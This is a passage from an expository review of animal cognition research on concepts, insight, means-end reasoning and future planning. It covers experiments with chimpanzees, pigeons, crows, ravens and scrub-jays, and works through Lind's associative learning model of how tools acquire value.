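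They suggest as a "live hypothesis" that animals make goal-directed choices without any concepts. One piece of evidence is that macaques trained to respond to white dots moving to the right often have trouble when the dots turn black. Another is that rats need incentive learning. A person who had never drunk sugar solution when thirsty could still reason that it is a liquid and that liquids quench thirst. A rat cannot make this inference if nothing in its representation of the solution stands for "liquid". However, Shipley and Colwill (1996) found that thirsty rats sometimes worked for the solution without ever having drunk it when thirsty, though the solution in their study was weaker and so more like water.

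Shea and colleagues also looked for evidence that humans use concepts in the same decision system. In an experiment by Koechlin and Jubault, people who switched between sorting rules showed extra activity in a part of the brain that also handles grammar. Shea and colleagues think this activity may reflect the use of concepts. The evidence is thin, because Koechlin and Jubault had attributed the activity to the way the task nested some actions inside others. If the hypothesis is true, however, animals and humans both act for the sake of results but differ in kind in how they choose what to do. An account of reasoning without language would then support Adler's side.

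### Acting for a reason and considering it

Caroline Arruda, a philosopher, and Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist known for his scepticism about what apes understand, try to show that chimpanzees are agents even if they cannot think about their own thoughts. They begin with people. A person who jumps at a loud noise is not acting for a reason. If she compares two tools and takes the cane because it will pull the flour off a high shelf, she has a reason and treats it as hers, which Arruda and Povinelli call reason-considered action. They think most of what we do lies between the two, and they call it reason-directed action. When we stir soup or drive home with our minds elsewhere, a want and a belief guide us, but we do not think about either.

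An ape that picks up the long stick because it wants the banana, and has something like a belief that the stick will reach, acts in the same way. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, had already distinguished actions that are in fact reasonable from actions the agent takes to be reasonable, but he called only the latter "done for reasons". Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, also separates agency from full-blown belief. She cites experiments in which one-year-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. When the obstacle disappeared, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped, as though they expected it to go straight. Children seem to understand goals before they understand beliefs. The experiments are evidence about how humans think of agents, but they don't settle which animals are agents.

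Arruda and Povinelli's main example is a chimpanzee called Megan. Povinelli had trained her to lift a 7-kilogram box onto a platform for a slice of banana. After four trials he swapped it for a box that looked identical but weighed 1.5 kilograms. She lifted it much too high, recovered and put it in the right place, and over the next trials she lifted it less high. Arruda and Povinelli take her mistake as a sign that she was aiming at something and expected the lift to go differently.

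The overshoot shows that she expected a heavy box, but not that she was lifting it because she wanted the banana, since a well-trained habit could include the same expectation about weight. An outcome devaluation test would have been better evidence. Driving home with one's mind elsewhere raises the same difficulty, because the driver may be pursuing a goal or following a habit. The category of reason-directed action seems to include some behaviour that would fail the belief and desire criteria.

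Arruda and Povinelli describe human agency as an enlarged version of a common natural ability, which sounds like a difference of degree. They also conclude that only humans have a system that supports true beliefs and desires, while chimpanzees have states that resemble them. By Adler's definition, that is a difference in kind. They treat how often the two species act alike as a matter of degree, since people seldom consider their reasons, but they accept a break in what each species can do. However, they assume this break from the start. They chose the hardest case for chimpanzee agency and say that their account would still hold if chimpanzees turned out to have more than this.

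There is some evidence that chimpanzees can consider reasons for believing something. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) hid food in one of several boxes at a sanctuary in Uganda and gave chimpanzees a clue to where it was, followed by another that sometimes pointed elsewhere. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes the method. The chimpanzees changed their choice when the new evidence was stronger than the old and generally kept to it when the new evidence was weaker. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the apes treated the clues as evidence and weighed them. If they are right, the difference between chimpanzees and humans in this ability begins to look like one of degree.

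Povinelli's experiments with hooked sticks suggest that chimpanzees do not understand their reasons for acting. He gave experienced chimpanzees a rigid hook and one with a springy end that bent uselessly. When both tools lay beside bananas, the apes soon gave up the springy one after seeing it bend. When they had to choose a tool first and carry it to the banana, they were content to take the springy one, even when it bent in their hands as they picked it up. An ape that understood why it had rejected the tool should have rejected it again. De Waal and Ferrari's warning about failed tests applies here too, since the apes may have forgotten or paid no attention to the hook until there was a banana in front of it. But that would mean their choices depended on what they could see at the time, as Köhler noticed, and anyone who thinks that apes reason as we do, only less far, has to explain why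 having to carry the tool a few steps made so much difference.

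## Whether animals work out a solution before they act

Povinelli's and Köhler's apes seem to have relied heavily on what was in front of them when they acted. But Köhler also thought that an ape that finds a solution suddenly and carries it out smoothly to the end has grasped the whole solution before moving.

Critics explain sudden solutions in other ways. An animal may have learned the separate actions earlier, in play or in training, and the new situation may trigger them in a useful order. Or it may make a chance movement, see the food come closer and repeat it.

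Experimenters can try to separate these explanations by limiting an animal's experience or blocking its view of the food. An animal that thinks a solution through needs to know something about sticks or strings, but it should not need practice in each action, and it should manage for a while without seeing the food move. An animal that combines learned actions should fail if it hasn't learned one of them. If an animal relies on watching the food approach, it should succeed as a beginner when it can see the food but get stuck when it can't.

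### Sticks and boxes in play

Köhler often did not know what his apes had handled before he tested them. In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch published a test with six young chimpanzees raised in a laboratory colony. Food lay beyond the bars with a stick beside it, and only two of the six used the stick to rake in the food. One of those two had often used sticks before. Birch then left sticks with the animals for three days. After that, according to the review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, all six solved the problem within 20 seconds. Birch concluded that insight is "the integration into new patterns of activity of previously existent part-processes".

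Birch had not taught the chimpanzees to rake in food, so they seem to have learned something more general from play, perhaps that a stick extends the arm. His results count against the idea that an ape needs only to survey the scene, but they are compatible with thought, since reasoning about what a stick will do requires some knowledge of sticks. Because all six animals had the sticks for three days, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from play rather than from meeting the problem a second time.

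In *Innate Constituents of Complex Responses in Primates* (1952), the psychologist Paul Schiller described chimpanzees that had sticks or boxes to play with but no food to reach. They still fitted sticks together, piled up boxes, and climbed on the boxes and jumped. So an ape that joins two rods may not be trying to make a longer tool. This makes Sultan's first join less impressive, but it does not explain why he then ran to the bars and repaired the rod when it came apart.

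An animal's past experience matters just as much in more recent reports. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) hung food out of reach of three elephants. One of them, a seven-year-old male, moved a large plastic cube into place and stood on it, without trial and error beforehand. He later fetched the cube from other places. Foerder and colleagues could rule out trial and error during their tests, but the elephant may have learned what he could do with a cube long before the tests began.

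### Eleven pigeons and a toy banana

Pigeons do not normally push objects towards a target or climb on them to reach something, so an experimenter can decide which of these skills a bird learns. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues used eleven pigeons to recreate Köhler's box-and-banana test in *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984).

Four of the birds received full training. Each learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot on the chamber wall, with no banana present. In separate sessions, it learned to climb on a box fixed to the floor and peck a toy banana above it. It also spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at the banana. In the test, the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere.

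Three of these birds behaved almost identically. They stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then they suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana, glancing up to correct their course. They stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked the banana. This took one or two minutes. The fourth bird took 24 minutes, mostly under strong filming lights, and finished within four minutes once the experimenters had dimmed them. A fifth bird had learned both skills but not to give up jumping. It flew at the banana for several minutes and then used the box.

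The other six birds lacked part of the training. Two had not learned to climb and never got to the banana, even with the box directly beneath it. Two had not learned to push and left the box where it was. The last two had learned to push the box but not to aim it, and they pushed it all over the floor. After more than 14 minutes, one of them happened to stop near the banana, then climbed up and pecked it.

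Epstein and colleagues explained the successful performances without assuming that the bird had a plan, arguing that each step produced the sight that set off the next. At first the sight of the banana and the sight of the box prompted different actions, which made the bird look puzzled. It soon stopped stretching for the banana because it had learned that this was useless, which left it facing the box and pushing. Pushing the box created the arrangement in which the bird had learned to climb and peck.

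The weak point in this explanation is the direction of the pushing, since the experimenters had rewarded the birds only for pushing the box to a green spot. Epstein and colleagues said they did not yet know why the birds aimed at the banana instead. But they found that birds that had not been trained to peck the banana ignored it, and pushed the box towards it only after learning to peck it. Perhaps the banana had become a target in the same way as the spot, but that describes what happened more than it explains it.

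*The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a pigeon that learned, in separate training, to open a door, push a box, climb and peck a banana. In the test, the box stood behind the closed door, and the bird reached the banana in just under four minutes. Along the way, it pecked several times at the door when it was already open. It also twice climbed on the box when the box was only halfway across the floor, and stretched for the banana, which was still too far away. We would expect these mistakes if learned actions were competing with one another, but they are odd for a bird carrying out a plan.

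An animal that has only combined what it was taught can therefore show Köhler's signs of insight: the pause, the sudden start and the smooth finish. But the pigeon results do not show that chimpanzees solve the problem in the same way. Even a bird that understood what boxes are for might fail if it did not know how to push and climb.

A better test is to give an animal two objects it has learned to use equally well, only one of which can solve the problem. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, first repeated the original result with two birds, which reached the banana in 128 and 166 seconds. One of them had failed an earlier test because its training had not taught it to stop pushing the box, and it pushed the box around for 20 minutes. Cook and Fowler then trained pigeons to push both a box they could stand on and one they could not. When the birds had to reach the banana with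 both boxes available, they moved the useless box as much as the useful one.

By this standard Sultan did better, since he gave up trying to join two tubes when he saw that one had a closed end. New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, make a mistake more like the pigeons'. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, gave crows an apparatus that released food when something heavy fell down a tube onto a platform. Some crows began dropping objects in a way that looked insightful, but they ignored how heavy the objects were.

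### Pulling up a string

Writers have described birds pulling up food on a string since at least the sixteenth century. The bird reaches down from its perch, pulls up a length of string, steps on it to hold it and pulls again. Some parrots and members of the crow family do this almost at once. In *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo*, Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara (2021) report that seven of twelve cockatoos got the food on their first attempt. Because the bird has to repeat several steps before it can eat, many observers supposed it had imagined the result beforehand.

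In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling in New Caledonian Crows*, Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) proposed that the sight of the meat coming closer might itself act as a reward. A bird that pulls the string and lets go sees the meat drop back. If it happens to step on the string, the meat stays nearer, so it repeats the action. A crow could then solve the task quickly while learning only one step at a time.

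To test this, the researchers hung the string through a hole three centimetres wide in a sheet of plywood. A crow could see the meat only from directly above the hole, where it is hard to judge whether the meat is getting nearer. The researchers caught twelve wild crows and divided them into three groups of four. One group practised on an ordinary string first. The other two had no practice, but one of them could watch the meat from the side in a mirror.

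With the ordinary string, three of the four crows in the first group got the meat on their first trial and the fourth on its second. Once they had succeeded, they stepped after 96% of their pulls. With the hole, the same birds stepped after only 56% of their pulls and made ten times as many errors, although each still got the meat in at least two of ten trials. They made errors in 9% of attempts when they had just looked down the hole and in 63% when they had not.

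Only one of the four unpractised crows got the meat through the hole. It first succeeded on its fifth trial and improved gradually. Another pulled at the string 188 times without stepping on it. With the mirror, two of four unpractised crows succeeded, and those two worked about as efficiently as the practised birds.

Taylor and colleagues called these results inconclusive because there were so few birds. All four practised crows got worse with the hole, but if the hole made no difference, four birds would all change in that direction with a probability of

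(1/2)⁴ = 0.0625

This is the strongest result the statistical test could give with four birds, and it still misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Only one more bird succeeded in the mirror group than in the group without a mirror.

The practised crows' difficulties are compatible with planning, because carrying out a plan also takes sight. Someone who knows exactly how to thread a needle does it badly in poor light. This is also a problem for Taylor and colleagues' prediction that a crow with a mental picture of the solution would do nearly as well through the hole as without it. The unpractised crows are better evidence against planning, since three of them stepped on the string at least once but then failed to repeat this enough times to get the meat.

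The Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012) describes a follow-up by the same laboratory. The crows saw two strings laid out flat, only one of which was attached to food, and the strings had enough slack that the first pulls did not bring the food nearer. No crow reliably chose the attached string, and only one ever got the food. People given the task succeeded. This is stronger evidence than the experiment with the hole, because the crows could see the whole layout and lacked only the reward of watching the food approach. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* reports a similar failure in a New Zealand parrot that is quick to pull up an ordinary string.

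Jacobs (2017) found a different result in his doctoral thesis, *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids*. He and his colleagues tested apes, peafowl and several species of the crow family on strings that did not move the food on the first pulls. Most of the animals kept pulling until they had the whole string, so they did not need to see progress at every step. But the crows and their relatives seemed to choose between strings at random, without working out which one would bring the food.

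Taylor's crows also had trouble seeing which string led to the meat. When both strings hung straight down, one holding meat and the other a stone, the twelve crows chose the meat in 91% of trials. When the strings crossed, they did no better than chance, or preferred the string that started directly above the meat. Köhler's apes had relied on appearances similarly.

The feedback account still has to explain why species differ so much. Every bird can learn from rewards, yet Taylor and colleagues cite a study in which only 6% of goldfinches and 35% of siskins pulled up the food within an hour. They suggest that crows and parrots, which have larger forebrains, more quickly connect what they see with what they do. If so, crows do better because they learn faster from their movements, not because they work out the movements beforehand.

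### Tools kept out of sight

Birds that fail to plan with strings might still plan with tools. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) tested 14 wild-caught crows on tasks that required using one tool to get another. They used a wooden screen with a large compartment on each of three sides, so a crow could see into only one compartment at a time.

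In one version, the crow started with a stick. One compartment held a stone inside a tube, another held a second stick inside a tube, and the last held meat on a platform that only a falling stone would release. The crow had to use its stick to get the stone and then carry the stone to the meat. It made an error if it went for the second stick or took its own stick straight to the meat. Another version reversed the order, so the crow had to use a stone to get a stick.

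The crows could look into every compartment for a minute beforehand, and they picked up the first tool within 15 seconds of their inspection. In the second year of the study, the experimenters also counted it as an error if a crow carried a tool to one apparatus and then turned away to try another, so the crow had to choose from memory where to go.

| Task | Crows tested | Crows that got 16 of 20 trials right |
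|---|---|---|
| Use a stick to get a stone | 14 | 11 |
| Use a stone to get a stick | 14 | 4 |
| Both tasks mixed with a shortcut | 8 | 4 |
| Choose between two apparatuses, starting with a stick | 3 | 3 |
| Choose between two apparatuses, starting with a stone | 3 | 1 |

The mixed task is the most informative. In shortcut trials, the crow had a stone and the meat was on a platform, so the correct choice was to go straight there and ignore the sticks on the way. In other trials it also had a stone, but the meat was in a tube, so it had to get a stick first. A crow that used its stone on the nearest suitable apparatus would often choose wrongly. To choose correctly, it had to remember where both the meat and the tools were.

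Gruber and colleagues call their results the first conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead with tools, and the review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* accepts this. There is strong evidence that some crows remember tools they can't see and use that memory to choose. One crow, Saturn, got all of its first 20 stick trials right. A crow guessing between two compartments would do that about once in a million times.

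It is less clear how much the crows worked out for themselves. In training, they had learned to bring the right tool to an apparatus that was out of view, and they made about 31 errors on average before they could do this with the tools in separate compartments. Most needed more than 20 trials on the first task, and each correct trial ended with meat, so some may have learned from the reward which choice to make. In the task with two apparatuses, a crow could make the right first move by following a trained rule of taking sticks to tubes, though it would still have to remember which compartment held the tube. Gruber and colleagues leave open whether a crow represents the whole route or only the main points at which it must choose.

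### Two meanings of insight

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "insight". Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, argues that psychologists who study humans and those who study animals use it to mean different things. Research on humans often uses puzzles such as joining nine dots in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. People get stuck because they assume the lines must stay inside the square. Those who solve the puzzle come to see the problem differently, and typically report a sudden "aha" feeling.

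Animals cannot report such a feeling. Most researchers who study them follow the British zoologist W. H. Thorpe, who in 1956 defined insight as the sudden production of a new and useful response without trial and error. They usually add that the response must not result from associative learning. Shupe points out that some psychologists think human insight does result from association, so these psychologists may reject a condition that animal researchers treat as essential.

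Thorpe's definition is also too broad. Shupe imagines a tall man with a back injury who can no longer reach the pancake mix on the top shelf. He considers what he could stand on, fetches a chair and knocks the box down with his cane. He does this smoothly on his first try, so his behaviour meets Thorpe's definition. But he was never stuck and had no "aha" moment, so a psychologist who studies humans would not call it insight. Shupe thinks most supposed cases of animal insight are like this one.

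She proposes that researchers ask about means-end reasoning instead. This is a better question because experimenters can tell from it what to vary. The useless box in Cook and Fowler's experiment tests whether a pigeon understands what the box contributes, which researchers can find out without knowing how the pigeon feels when it succeeds.

Shupe's criticism applies more to Thorpe's followers than to Köhler, who asked whether a solution fitted the whole layout. Changing the question also does not remove the difficulty of ruling out association. Shupe thinks some experiments have ruled it out, such as those in which rooks drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach. But she notes that some researchers suspect that these birds, too, repeat whatever action brings the food visibly closer.

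### How far perceptual immediacy holds

Some of Gruber's crows could choose a tool without seeing it and the reward together, as could some of the gorillas and orangutans that Mulcahy, Call and Dunbar tested. Animals are therefore not generally limited to solving problems whose parts are all in view. These results also count against Vygotsky, who thought that such planning needs speech.

This account holds up better for how animals first find a solution, which is when Köhler found the effect strongest. Most of the unpractised crows failed when they could not clearly see what the string was doing, and Gruber's crows could do without sight only after long training with the same kinds of tools. It is still unclear whether an animal can invent a new use for an object it has to remember.

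The crows also had to remember the tools only briefly, because they had looked into the compartments no more than about a minute earlier. They wanted the meat throughout.

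## Whether animals prepare for a situation that is not present

Someone who packs sandwiches straight after breakfast is preparing to be hungry later, somewhere else. In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued that only humans can act now to meet a need they will feel only later. Their claim, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, is named after the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler. Kabadayi (2017), in *Planning and inhibition in corvids*, gives the example of a predator that has just eaten and so poses no danger to its prey, whereas a human who has just eaten may still go hunting because he can foresee being hungry tomorrow.

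Suddendorf and Corballis thought that people look ahead by mental time travel, in which they relive events from their own past and experience possible future ones in advance. They drew on the psychologist Endel Tulving, who in 1972 had distinguished episodic memory, the recollection of particular events, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge. For example, people know where and when they were born through semantic memory, since they do not remember being born.

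*Planning Primates* (Osvath, 2010) describes K.C., the patient who provided Tulving's main evidence. After a motorcycle accident, K.C. kept his language and most of his general knowledge but could not recall a single event from his life. He said his mind was "blank" when he tried to think about his own future, and compared the feeling to being asleep. People therefore seem to need episodic memory to imagine what may happen to them. Suddendorf and Corballis believed that animals lack episodic memory and concluded that they cannot mentally travel forwards in time either. Kabadayi points out that nobody had yet run an experiment on planning in animals at the time.

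Tulving later proposed a test that does not need language. He took it from an Estonian children's story about a girl who dreams of a party with chocolate pudding. She cannot have any because the guests have to bring their own spoons, so the next night she goes to bed holding one. In a spoon test, an animal or child has to pick up an object in one place because it will be useful later in another. Köhler's proposed two-room experiment had much the same form.

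The girl with the spoon is preparing for a party that is out of sight and for pudding she cannot yet eat, and she presumably pictures the party. An animal might do only part of this. An ape could keep a tool for a box in the next room while already wanting the food inside. A bird could learn that a certain room has no food in the mornings and store food for a hunger it does not yet feel, without picturing itself in that room. Experiments on an absent place, an absent need and an imagined event therefore have to be judged separately.

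### Apes that saved tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested five bonobos and five orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). Each ape first learned to use a tool to get a reward out of an apparatus. In the test, the apparatus was in view but blocked, and the ape could choose from one suitable tool and three useless ones. After five minutes the ape had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, which was now open. It could get the reward only if it had taken the suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

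The apes did this more often than expected by chance. They also succeeded in a second experiment, with a 14-hour delay, and in a third, in which they could not see the apparatus when they chose a tool. Apes can therefore prepare for a task at a place they cannot see, which is further evidence against Vygotsky.

Mulcahy and Call worried that the apes had simply learned that carrying a certain object brings a reward. In a fourth experiment, they rewarded new apes for bringing back the right tool but did not let them use it. These apes brought it on only 2 of 16 occasions, according to Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*. Mulcahy and Call took this to show that the earlier apes had been planning to use the tool. But the new apes' task was more unusual, because the tool was connected with the food only by the experimenters' decision to reward bringing it back.

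Mathias and Helena Osvath (2008) let two chimpanzees and an orangutan choose between a treat they could eat at once and a tool that would get them a reward in another room more than an hour later. *Why might animals remember?* reports that the apes in some cases preferred the tool. Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, note that the apes in this study did not value extra tools when one was enough for the task. This counts against the objection that the tool had become attractive in itself through its connection with food, because a second tool of the same kind should then have been attractive too.

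Apes have done less well with tokens, objects that a person will exchange for food. Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck (2008) found that chimpanzees did not collect and save the correct tokens for an exchange an hour later. They suggested that chimpanzees can plan only when the result depends on their own behaviour, as it does with a tool, rather than on somebody else's. Kabadayi's summary of later work reports that chimpanzees succeeded with tokens in a 2013 study but again did markedly worse than other apes in a 2014 study. Bräuer and Call mention another possible reason for the 2008 failure. Tokens had always been available during the chimpanzees' many training sessions, so the animals had never needed to keep any.

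Monkeys have mostly failed to prepare for a situation that is not present. Long-tailed macaques readily used a tool when they could see both the tool and the food, but not when they had to secure the tool beforehand, so knowing how to use a tool is not enough to make an animal save it. Köhler saw a similar pattern in the chimpanzee Tschego.

### Sticks made in advance

The psychologists William Roberts and Miranda Feeney (2009) objected that an ape might take a tool because it knows what the tool does, without anticipating that it will need the tool an hour later. Bräuer and Call tried to answer this objection by giving apes something that was useless until the apes had worked on it.

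The experiment included 14 chimpanzees, four bonobos and seven orangutans. Each ape received two soft wooden boards, which it could bite or split into sticks, and faced an apparatus with eight tubes. A stick pushed into a tube would knock out one grape, but the ape could not get the stick back. The tubes stayed blocked for eight minutes, and then the ape had either 120 or 50 seconds to use them. In some trials all eight tubes held a grape, and in others only one did. In other trials the tubes were empty and eight grapes lay on a table, so the ape needed no tool.

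Apes prepared tools mainly when they needed them. The group that had 120 seconds prepared tools on most of the trials with eight grapes in the tubes, and on fewer of the other trials. However, the apes made fewer than two sticks per trial in advance when they needed eight, and they did not prepare more when they had less time. Preparing may not have helped them much, since some apes could make a stick in five to ten seconds once the tubes were open and still got most of the grapes.

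This is good evidence that apes make tools to suit a task they cannot start yet. But the apparatus was in front of them while they worked, and they presumably wanted the grapes, so their situation was much like Sultan's when he gnawed his board. The experiment therefore does not refute Adler's claim about tools made for remote contingencies.

### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave similar tests to five hand-raised ravens. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so success could not easily come from an inherited habit. The birds learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to hand a bottle cap to a person in exchange for food. They also had a chance to learn that several other objects were useless.

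In the first test, the experimenters showed the raven the box with food inside but no stone to open it with, then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they let the bird pick one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after that. In the bottle-cap version, someone who had never bartered with the bird offered the tray, and the person who did barter arrived 15 minutes later. Four ravens took part in each version at first, but only three were left in the later stone tests, partly because one bird had learned to open the box without a stone.

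| Test | Stone chosen | Bottle cap chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute delay, small treat also on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| No delay, small treat also on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath point out that the ravens chose correctly on every first trial, before any of them could have learned that an object taken now would be useful after the delay. The ravens also resisted the treat more often when they could use the stone or cap straight away. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the length of the delay should have made no difference if the object simply had a value of its own.

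Several psychologists were unconvinced. Robert Hampton wrote that the study does not demonstrate planning in ravens. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf published a critical reply in the same year. In Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?*, Redshaw and Taylor explained the main objection, which is that the ravens might have learned to associate the stone with excellent food and so preferred it to objects that had never brought them anything. On this account, a raven could choose correctly the first time because of its training, which lasted 35 trials for the bottle cap, without thinking about the next 15 minutes.

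### How a stone acquires value

Johan Lind, who studies animal behaviour at Stockholm University, worked out this objection in a computer model. The model keeps two kinds of number in memory. One, written *v*, is the value of performing a certain behaviour at a certain sight, such as picking up a stone on seeing it. The other, written *w*, is the value that a sight has acquired by coming before something good. Food also has a fixed inborn value, *u*. If an animal sees S, performs behaviour B and then meets S′, the model changes both numbers:

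change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate α sets how far each number moves towards the value of whatever came next. Acquired value counts as well as inborn value, so over repeated trials the food's value spreads backwards, first to the box and then to the stone. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers rely on it when they follow a click with food so often that the animal will work for the click.

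Take Lind's settings, in which α is 0.2, good food is worth 6 and every behaviour starts with a value of 1. Suppose also that the acquired values start at zero, and ignore the small cost that Lind attaches to each action. On the first training trial, the raven picks up the stone and comes to the box, which is not yet worth anything, so the value of picking up the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. The raven then uses the stone and gets food, which raises the value of the box to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, the box is already worth something when the raven reaches it, and the value of picking up the stone begins to rise:

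0.8 + 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88

Lind counted at least eight trials with the stone, and after eight the value of picking it up has reached about 3.15. Lind also assumed that the raven had tried each useless object five times and got nothing, so the value of picking one up has dropped to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Now the raven faces the tray for the first time. In the model, the chance of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so the better option usually wins but not always. With one stone and three useless objects, the chance that the raven takes the stone is

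e^3.15 / (e^3.15 + 3 × e^0.33) ≈ 23.3 / 27.5 ≈ 0.85

The real ravens took the stone in 89% of their choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The simulated raven also does well, without representing the return of the box. It can also choose the stone over a small treat. If taking the treat has a value of 2, as the treat itself has in Lind's simulations, the simulated raven is about three times as likely to take the stone as the treat.

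Without acquired values, the value of picking up a stone would shrink with every trial, because doing so never produces food directly. After eight trials it would be about 0.17, and the raven would choose the stone only 22% of the time. Lind found the same contrast between learning with and without acquired values in his full simulations. Thorndike's theory is too simple to explain the ravens' choices, but a modest extension of it may be enough.

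Lind simulated 500 animals going through each of the two studies, all with the same settings. His simulated ravens did better than his simulated apes, as the real ones did, because the ravens had more training and a chance to learn which objects were useless. The ravens' choices also worsened when there was a treat and a delay, and became almost perfect when there was a treat and no delay. Kabadayi and Osvath had thought this improvement was evidence of planning. In the model, it happens because the birds could get food immediately from every correct choice in the final test.

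Other results fit the model less well. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did and were less tempted away from the bottle cap by a treat. The largest mismatch was in Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment, where the real apes seldom brought back a tool they could not use, but the simulated apes did so more often. Lind suggests that the apes may have found the link between tool and reward unclear. He could bring the model closer to the data by giving each action a larger penalty, but adjusting the model after seeing the results gives it weak support. The model does not cover food storing because it does not include changing states such as hunger.

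Lind concludes that nobody can rule out an associative explanation of the two studies' results. The title of Stockholm University's announcement, *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, makes a stronger claim. A model that matches the ravens' behaviour shows that the behaviour does not require foresight, but the ravens may still have had foresight.

In a reply to their critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in matters for which the animal has no inborn tendency. Lind accepts that his simulated animals plan by this definition, although they cannot imagine an outcome or travel mentally in time. Meeting the definition is therefore no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. An experiment has to distinguish the simulated raven, which never represents the future, from a bird that does.

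### Choosing among tools that have all worked

Redshaw and Taylor suggested that an experimenter could offer the raven a second tool that had brought just as much good food but would not work on the coming task. Or the experimenter could destroy the box in front of the raven and see whether it still took the stone.

Psychologists had tested foresight in children for some years before anyone used the first of these controls with crows. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds learned to open a box of stickers with a key of a certain shape. The experimenter then swapped the key for a broken one and took the child to another room to play. After 15 minutes, the child could choose one of four differently shaped keys to take back. Four-year-olds tended to choose the right one, but three-year-olds did not. According to *A novel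 test of flexible planning in relation to executive function*, three-year-olds can choose the right tool for a need they have now, so they seem to have difficulty with the delay.

Kabadayi and Osvath said that their ravens did better than four-year-olds in a comparable task. But the ravens had much more practice, and the children's success may be partly due to association. Kate Dickerson and colleagues (2018) showed children a problem and then let them choose between two objects that they had learned to value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five did no better than chance, even though they remembered which problem they had seen. A child can therefore pass an ordinary spoon test without foresight, by picking the object that turned out well before.

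Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) gave crows this harder kind of test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team included Suddendorf and Taylor as well as researchers who had claimed that birds plan, and they preregistered their method.

The crows first learned that a stick gets meat out of a tube, a stone makes a platform collapse, and a hook works a dispenser. They then learned a routine with the tube alone. A crow saw the tube with food in it for a minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a small piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it could go back to the tube. In some trials the tube held only apple and the tray held meat, so the best choice was to eat the meat rather than take a tool for the tube. Four of the nine crows completed all this training.

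In the test, each crow saw the platform and the dispenser in alternating trials instead of the tube. The right choice was now the stone or the hook, although the stick had brought the crow the most food during the routine. One crow chose correctly in nine of its ten trials, two did so in seven and the fourth in three. A crow picking at random from the five objects would get seven or more trials right less than 0.1% of the time. If the birds had learned to ignore the ball and the apple and picked at random from the three tools, they would do so about 2% of the time.

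Lind's model, as he applied it to the ravens, cannot easily explain these results. All three tools had acquired value and the stick should have had the most, so the simulated crow would have tended to take the stick regardless of which device it had just seen. To succeed, the crows had to choose a tool based on their memory of a particular device.

But the memory could do this by association. The crows had already learned to use the stone on the platform and the hook on the dispenser. Remembering the platform might bring the stone to mind and make it more attractive, without the crow thinking about going back. Boeckle and colleagues say they cannot completely rule out associative learning, though they think it unlikely because of the delays and the new combination of devices and routine. They suggest removing or destroying the device after the crow has seen it. A crow that expected to use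 the stone should then settle for the apple, while one that merely connected the stone with the platform should still take the stone. The study is the best evidence of foresight about a tool in any animal, but it is not conclusive, because it tested only four birds and this control has not yet been done.

None of these tool experiments tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the animals already wanted the food and would have eaten it at once if they could. Kabadayi argues that adding a tempting treat helps test the hypothesis, because the animal has to weigh a present desire against a future one. But a raven that passes up a small treat may just want the larger one more, which does not require it to expect a desire it currently lacks.

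### Food for the next morning

Birds that store food offer a more direct test of the hypothesis. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) kept eight scrub-jays in one of two compartments each morning, alternating between the two. The birds always found breakfast in one compartment and never in the other. They received only powdered food, which they could not store, until one evening they unexpectedly got whole items and could put them in either compartment. According to *Time in mind*, the birds had already eaten their fill, and on average they stored about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

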